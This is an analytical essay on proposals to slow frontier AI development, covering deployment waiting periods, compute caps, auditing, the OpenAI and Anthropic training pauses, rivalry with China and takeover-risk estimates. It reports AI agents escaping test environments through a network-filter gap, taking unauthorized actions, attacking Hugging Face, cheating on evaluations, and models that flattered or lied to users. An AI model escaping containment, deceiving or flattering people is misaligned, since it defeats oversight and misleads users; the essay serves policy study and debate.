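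In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI development to estimate that a 60-day wait before each new AI model is used in research would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because research continues with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

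The faster models improve, the more a fixed delay in using them slows research. Suppose a company always does its research with a model that is 60 days old. If the research speed possible with the newest models doubles every year, the company works at 89% of that speed (2^(−60/365)). If it doubles every three months, the company works at 63%.

| Wait | Research speed, if it doubles every year | Research speed, if it doubles every three months |
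|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 90% |
| 60 days | 89% | 63% |
| 90 days | 84% | 50% |

A 60-day wait can add up to a delay of 126 days because the loss recurs with each new model and slower research also postpones later models. The wait would cause no delay if AI did not speed up research.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made similar estimates for earlier milestones, giving medians from very wide distributions.

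| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The two sets of estimates agree well, but they come from the same group's modelling, so an error in its assumptions would affect both. Lifland also assumed, in the proposal's favour, that the 60-to-90-day rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law passed later, or one that covers only large improvements, would cause less delay.

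In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give alignment work "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait gains about a third of a year. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting beyond the first 14 adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a wait of about six months would produce a one-year delay. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models at least nine months old in AI research.

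Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, even if six more generations of Claude follow once AI takes over its own development. The six waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter if research continued with older models during each wait. Lifland sees the experiment more favorably because it gives a company practice in working under such a rule.

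### Checking that a company has waited

Outsiders can't easily see which model a company's researchers are using. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during or after training) with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so the auditor would notice if the developer later swapped in a different model.

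The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. During the wait, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing, though they could continue to train it. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model already causing damage. A whole model family would fall under the rule as soon as any checkpoint was substantially better than the last model to finish its wait, to keep developers from avoiding the rule through many small upgrades.

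A hash proves that a model existed by a certain date. To check that nobody used an unregistered model, an auditor would also need usage records, or people inside the company such as embedded evaluators.

Patel suggests that no model be allowed to help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days, a condition that outsiders could observe more easily. If the 90 days had begun with Fable's release in June, Anthropic's researchers would have had to wait until September to use Mythos Preview. Many more people would also have had a chance to find the model's faults before it helped build the next one.

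Patel answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that such models are even more dangerous when used for AI research. This argument is strong when the danger is that a model might act on its own, because research gives it access to the systems that produce its successor. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a model that reliably follows instructions could help a terrorist who got past its filters, while the company's own staff could use it quite safely. Patel's rule would also push a company to release such a model widely and soon, which Project Glasswing tried to avoid.

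### Limits on AI-driven research

A stronger measure would restrict AI research itself, whichever model does it. The AI Futures Project favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei would instead block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Greenblatt's formula from earlier gives a rough idea of what a cap on experiment compute would do. If a cap halved that compute and nothing else changed, algorithms would improve at 73% of their former pace (0.5^0.45). Overall progress would run at about 82% of its former pace, because training runs would still get larger. To offset researchers working four times as fast, a government would have to cut experiment compute by more than 80%. A cap would therefore have to be severe to stop an acceleration already under way, though a mild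 one could keep extra chips from adding to it.

Under a cap on research computing, a company could still serve customers, and could sell them the chip time that its researchers gave up. The cap would be hard to check, though. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity, but the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. If safety research is exempt, a company also has a reason to label as much work as possible as safety research.

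With capability thresholds, a regulator doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of computing, but it has to judge whether safety has improved enough. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable given the current state of the science, though he agrees that the government should have the power to block a model.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused part of its development in 2026.

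| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra had critical hacking ability | An agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filter |
| Announced | August | 25 September |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | At most 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
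| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | ChatGPT and the service for outside software developers |
| What changed | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No live internet access in frontier training |

The effects of the first pause lasted well beyond the two weeks. On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

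Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. In September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter for the Domain Name System, which translates website names into addresses. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

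OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training, although the old run had already penalised this kind of escape. It resumed other frontier training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The second pause gave OpenAI time to close the known gap, but not to find all the others. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

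Anthropic also paused the riskier reinforcement learning on its unreleased models for several weeks, after reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its own security tests and finding three in which Claude got out of the test environment. Most of the work had already resumed by 1 September, when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered the pause.

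Outsiders could hardly have detected any of these pauses from test scores. Two weeks of progress at the recent rate adds about half an ECI point, and the margin of error is about three points. Somebody has to see the training records to confirm a pause. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI has begun to let outside assessors work inside the company.

### Gains that pile up

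When one part of AI development is delayed, the rest can continue. For example, Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run by six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the actual delay is slightly longer.

Delaying a training run gives researchers time to find improvements. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, six weeks of research has the same effect as adding about 13% more computing power (3^(42/365) ≈ 1.13). The delayed model is therefore better than the one that would have been trained on time, and evaluators face a larger step from the previous model. For this reason, annawang would restrict the use of a new checkpoint but let the company continue training. A ban on training would also give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

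### Rivals and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. The 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's model is about as long as the usual gap between the leading US companies. If they all waited, they would lose a third to two-thirds of their six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. The comparison is rough, because the delay would build up gradually and Chinese developers may speed up or slow down in the meantime.

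Companies have already weakened commitments under this pressure. According to The Next Web, Anthropic in February dropped its 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures in place, and now commits only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. An agreement between governments could reduce the pressure. In September President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

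AI companies in the United States can't simply agree to slow down together, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they offer customers, and a joint delay of better models could count as one. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei calls some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support.

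A company can still decide on its own to pause or wait, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A law requiring every developer to wait would also avoid most of the problem with agreements between rivals, because each company would be obeying the government instead. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government in a letter to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

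### Using the time

A delay postpones AI's benefits even if no one uses the time to reduce risk. By the earlier break-even figures, a 126-day delay is worthwhile if it cuts each person's risk of death by about 0.01 percentage points when only income is at stake, or by about 0.17 points if earlier AI would certainly halve the death rate. A company that spends the delay preparing its next training run may not reduce the risk by either amount.

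Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing after the summer's pauses. Amodei argues that researchers have far more to study in today's models than in those of 2023. Extra time is therefore more valuable now than it was then, as long as staff and computing power go to that research.

One remedy is to end a delay only when the company has met a stated condition. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. A waiting period could likewise require both a minimum number of days and a list of completed tests. Some faults may take more than 14 days to appear, such as those that develop when many agents work together or when a model keeps memories over a long task.

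## Why people disagree about acceptable speed

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants AI's benefits and agrees that safety matters, yet their proposals range from carrying on as before to a permanent ban. They disagree partly about values, but more about factual questions, such as how soon people could lose control of AI and how far the United States is ahead of China.

### Relying on companies and existing law

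David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks AI companies should make their own products safe and slow down on their own if they need to. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview, reports that Sacks agrees on this with Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had written that companies releasing unsafe models could face civil or even criminal cases. Liability has an advantage over advance approval because courts judge harms that have happened rather than forecasts.

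Sacks also rejects Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption that would let rival companies discuss safety. He thinks safety is a basic duty and companies shouldn't ask for anything in exchange. But he would accept transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks was asked about the danger to people and said "this is becoming a panic". Trump has dismissed the idea of AI escaping control and called the push for a slowdown politically motivated. Basu sums up the terms of the White House accord that six companies signed in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

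Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, gives a more philosophical reason for carrying on. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he doubts that anyone can foresee the future well enough to act on disaster scenarios, and trusts people to work things out along the way. This attitude is reasonable for problems people can fix afterwards, but it helps little with mistakes they can't undo.

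Liability has a similar limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a release that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. If waiting would cost it $20 billion, it has a financial reason to go ahead, even though society as a whole would be better off if it waited. Damages from ordinary fraud and faulty products are small enough for liability to work. The European Union will soon have evidence on how well it works, since strict product liability rules start there on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). These rules make the maker of a defective product pay for the damage even if nobody proves carelessness.

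Customers may not pressure AI companies to make their models safe. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz recalls that OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users so much that a vocal group still wants it back, and that people put up with o3's frequent lies because it was the best reasoning model at the time. He grants that customers value reliability, which has helped Anthropic, but thinks they value capability more. Mowshowitz chose these two examples, and lying about a spreadsheet is a much smaller fault than attacking another company.

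### Adapting institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they didn't mean "normal" as a slight.

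If clinical trials are delaying new cures, changing the pace of AI development won't do much to help or protect patients, and it is more useful to make drug testing faster and more efficient. Kapoor and colleagues reason about danger in the same way. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when a model is badly aligned or a criminal has it. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected part of AI safety. They accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but object when people treat the status quo as a goal in itself, as when they resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

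The weakness of relying on slow institutions is that they hold back only the uses of AI that need their cooperation. A hospital has to approve an AI system before doctors rely on it, but no institution had to adopt the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Resilience also takes time to build. By early November, open-source maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If models improve faster than people can repair software, slower frontier development would give people more time to build resilience, and the two approaches would support each other.

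### Preparing to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. The signatories argue that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They ask for the option to slow down but don't say when anyone should use it. One supporter warns, in a comment published with the statement, that pacing works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

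The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined the letter's claims and reached a similar position. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research, but much weaker evidence on how far this will speed up progress and how dangerous that would be. It therefore proposes an "if-then" rule. The government would work out which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers or making further automation safer. Under this rule, capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

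IFP recommends 23 preparatory steps, chosen to be cheap or to be useful even if the danger turns out to be small. For example, it wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, or about 25 cents per American. At $10 million per life, that is worth spending if it lowers each person's yearly risk of death by one in 40 million. IFP also fears that a government without a plan would respond to a disaster with crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

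An option helps only if people use it in time. Evidence that Anthropic might have doubled its pace by mid-July took almost four months to reach the public. If a threshold requires proof of that kind, the response may start well after the threshold is crossed. IFP's plan needs early indicators and someone with the authority to act on them, and so far neither exists.

### Pacing, and whether time is worth more than in 2023

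Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development now, without stopping it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, helps explain the case for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Developing AI safely depends on learning how to make it safe, judging the risk correctly, and being able to hold capability back when safety requires it. If safety research and risk assessment fall behind, restraint is the only protection left.

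Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The promise would mean more if Anthropic stated a test for what would change that belief.

Amodei did not always see much point in slowing down. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

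The second half of the claim is well supported. Researchers can now study agents that escape from test environments, coordinate attacks and cheat on evaluations, and they can check whether a change in training makes these failures rarer. Nobody could have run those experiments on GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

The first half is less convincing. Some work on weak models did carry over to strong ones. Years before 2023, Paul Christiano and others invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, and developers still build on it. Besides alignment research, the letter's signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and to help governments build a system of regulation. Neither task required stronger models. The United States still has no mandatory outside audits, and the EU's powers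 to enforce its rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026. Six more months could have brought such rules into force before the models that needed them were released.

A six-month pause in 2023 would have helped only if governments had used the time. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, notes that Congress has done little to rein in the AI industry, even though the industry's own leaders warn of catastrophe. Congress has not passed a federal law to do so in the three years since, so a six-month pause might not have led to one either.

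A developer can also use Amodei's reasoning to keep putting off a slowdown. If stronger models always teach researchers more, next year's models will be an even better reason to slow down than this year's. The reasoning supports slowing now only with the added claim that models are close to the point where a failure would be too large to learn from.

### Pausing or banning

Lifland and the AI Futures Project start from that second claim. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. The group therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, it thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without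 losing, while also trying to slow China down. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, considers loss of control more likely than not if the race continues.

Christiano wants a pause for a more specific reason, the risk of theft. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but spoke as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligent model while its developers were still trying to make it safe, and they could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw it going wrong. The pause would have a natural end, because outside experts can test security by trying to break in.

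Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the strongest measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department has rules and a process for reviewing models. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

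*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's leading models match experts on many examinations, so a court might decide that the bill bans some of them. The other part of the definition, the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what the sponsors fear but harder to test safely.

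Some opponents of a pause expect that it would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives most of the current progress, that frightened investors would not return after a pause, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds this fear strange because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

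Cheaper computing supports Grace's position on this point. Genewein and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $17 million in ten years (1.5^10 ≈ 58), even if nobody improved the algorithms. Far more organisations could then afford to restart. A permanent ban would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to watch many more places.

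A single company can also stop without waiting for a law. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one leading developer announces that it has stopped capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if others don't follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. It loses at most the time it spends paused, though that matters when companies are only a few months apart. The partial pauses of 2026 don't test the idea, because OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to their own security failures, not trying to get rivals to stop.

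### How fast and how dangerous

Christiano gives roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled makes this easier to believe, as does AI's recent success in mathematics. But IFP noted that, as of August, Epoch AI's scores showed no recent speed-up. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between work that a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

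The answer matters most to IFP, whose rule depends on it, and to Kapoor and colleagues, who plan to repeat their test as models improve. If agents began to produce papers that experts accepted, Kapoor and colleagues would lose one of their main reasons for expecting slower progress in AI research. Christiano and Lifland would have good reason to expect superintelligence later if the agents kept failing through 2027 while benchmark scores rose.

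Estimates of the danger are judgements because there are no past AI takeovers to count. Christiano puts the chance that AI takes over within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. His estimate depends partly on timing. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, a 10% risk and a one-third chance of superintelligence within the year imply about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives. Someone who accepts the 30% but gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving within the year gets a risk of 1.5%. The two could seem to disagree about whether AI is controllable when they mostly disagree about when superintelligence will arrive.

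The case for delay can depend on the size of the risk. By the earlier break-even figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about 0.48 percentage points of each person's risk of death, even if earlier AI were certain to halve the death rate. If a takeover would kill everyone, delay would have to remove about a twentieth of Christiano's 10% risk, but nearly half of a 1% risk. To oppose delay on these figures, Sacks would need to believe that the risk was very small or that delay would barely reduce it. A second attack like the one on Hugging Face, but with serious damage, would be hard to reconcile with Sacks's talk of panic. Millions of closely monitored runs without an escape would weaken the case for a pause, provided the monitoring was reliable.

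### Whether a year or two is enough

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, even with AI's help. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution while their abilities grow rapidly.

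Several imperfect approaches could still give a good chance that at least one works. If four approaches each had a 40% chance of working and succeeded or failed independently, at least one would work 87% of the time (1 − 0.6^4). If all four would fail for the same reason, for example because each relies on models reporting honestly, the chance stays at 40%. Researchers would also need to know which approach had worked before relying on it for a dangerous model.

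The available evidence comes from problems much easier than alignment. OpenAI's repairs after July's attack did not stop an agent from reaching the internet in September, and outsiders later found more vulnerabilities. This suggests that containment alone takes more than a few months to get right, but it doesn't show whether alignment would take two years or twenty. Developers could learn more by running the same tests every quarter and publishing how often their models exceed their instructions. A rapid, lasting fall in that rate would support Amodei's plan. If the rate hardly moved, a short slowdown would achieve little, and the remaining options would be Lifland's long international slowdown or accepting the risk.

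### The lead over China

Sacks and Lifland largely agree on how short the US lead is, but Sacks sees it as a reason not to slow down, while Lifland sees it as a reason to negotiate. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that in June Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation. Amodei gives a similar range of up to six to twelve months.

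The size of its lead also limits how much delay the United States can gain by itself, assuming Chinese developers continue at their present pace and the two countries would otherwise progress equally fast.

| US lead | US pace during the slowdown | Time until China draws level | Total delay to US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Complete stop | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | Half speed | 12 months | 6 months |
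| 9 months | Complete stop | 9 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | Half speed | 18 months | 9 months |

If the US slows to half speed, its lead over China lasts twice as long as it would under a full pause, but either way the US can delay its progress only by the length of its lead before China catches up. A nine-month lead therefore can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The rest has to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too. The shortfall matters less if Chinese companies depend on copying US models, because slower US progress would then slow them as well. IFP and Amodei both want tighter chip export controls, which could lengthen the lead.

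If Christiano is right that companies can't protect their model weights from theft, the United States could lose its AI lead overnight, whether or not it had slowed down. Better security is one of the few measures that support both Sacks's aim of staying ahead and Lifland's aim of gaining time.

Nobody yet knows whether China would agree to slow down. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Kokotajlo prefers a US–China deal that each side can verify. IFP wants to develop the means of verification first, including a data centre built so that outsiders can check what its chips are doing. If inspectors could do that reliably, there would be much less reason to fear that China would cheat, which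 is one of the main arguments against a joint slowdown. Under Lifland's plan, the United States would eventually resume development if China refused any inspection.

### What delay costs the sick and the poor

About 62 million people die every year. If a new AI system halved the death rate as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean about 31 million more deaths. No one has shown that any planned model would do this, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that trials take years, which is a good reason to doubt that it would happen quickly.

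Poor countries have the most to gain from better medicine and teaching, but in many of them few people use AI yet, so lack of access may hold them back more than the limits of today's best models do. Moving chips from research to serving users, as IFP suggests, could help people there more in the next few years than a stronger model would. That shift might do little for someone with an incurable disease, who needs a discovery that today's models can't make.

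Proof that new models were already lowering death rates would seriously weaken the case for a pause and strengthen wolajacy's. Evidence that trials and slow adoption were delaying most of the benefits would mean that less would be lost through Amodei's pacing or a pause. It would also strengthen the case for the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want, whatever happens at the frontier.

### Who should set the pace

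In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to company leaders designing their own regulation. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. Anthropic can also drop its voluntary commitments when they become inconvenient.

Embedded evaluators are Karpf's main example. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to admit supervisors and heavily fines those that don't comply. Karpf thinks AI evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will be tempted to apply, and those who earn as much will probably depend on the industry's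 money. METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that an outside group can resist some of this pressure.

Thompson also believes that Amodei is sincere, and points out that slowing down would solve business problems for the leading companies. Models have improved faster than the businesses around them, and a slower frontier would give companies time to catch up. Investors don't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delayed training run, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why investors bought, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that slowing down is purely a sacrifice.

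A rule can be sound even if it benefits the company proposing it. Hygiene inspections benefit restaurants that are already clean, and they also benefit customers. But the company's interest is a reason to check the details, such as who chooses the evaluators and whether the limits would ever bind the company itself. Amodei's outline would let the government block Anthropic's own models, which is hard to explain as a commercial advantage. Companies that say they need to go faster should get the same scrutiny.

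If companies shouldn't decide, it isn't obvious who should. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make its accord binding. But a president can also weaken such rules quickly. Congress has more democratic authority but moves slowly, as Amodei says political institutions do. Mowshowitz opposes laws that prescribe how companies train models, because a government could not undo a bad law fast enough. A law could avoid this problem by setting the goals and letting an expert agency change the technical limits, which is roughly what both Amodei and the sponsors of the ban propose.

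Grace thinks many people in the field are too afraid of involving the public. The limited evidence suggests that Americans would accept some delay. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. But the question combined safety with data security and didn't mention China, new cures or how long the delay would be. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would want a one-year delay that cost each of them $2,700 and lowered their risk of death by a stated amount.
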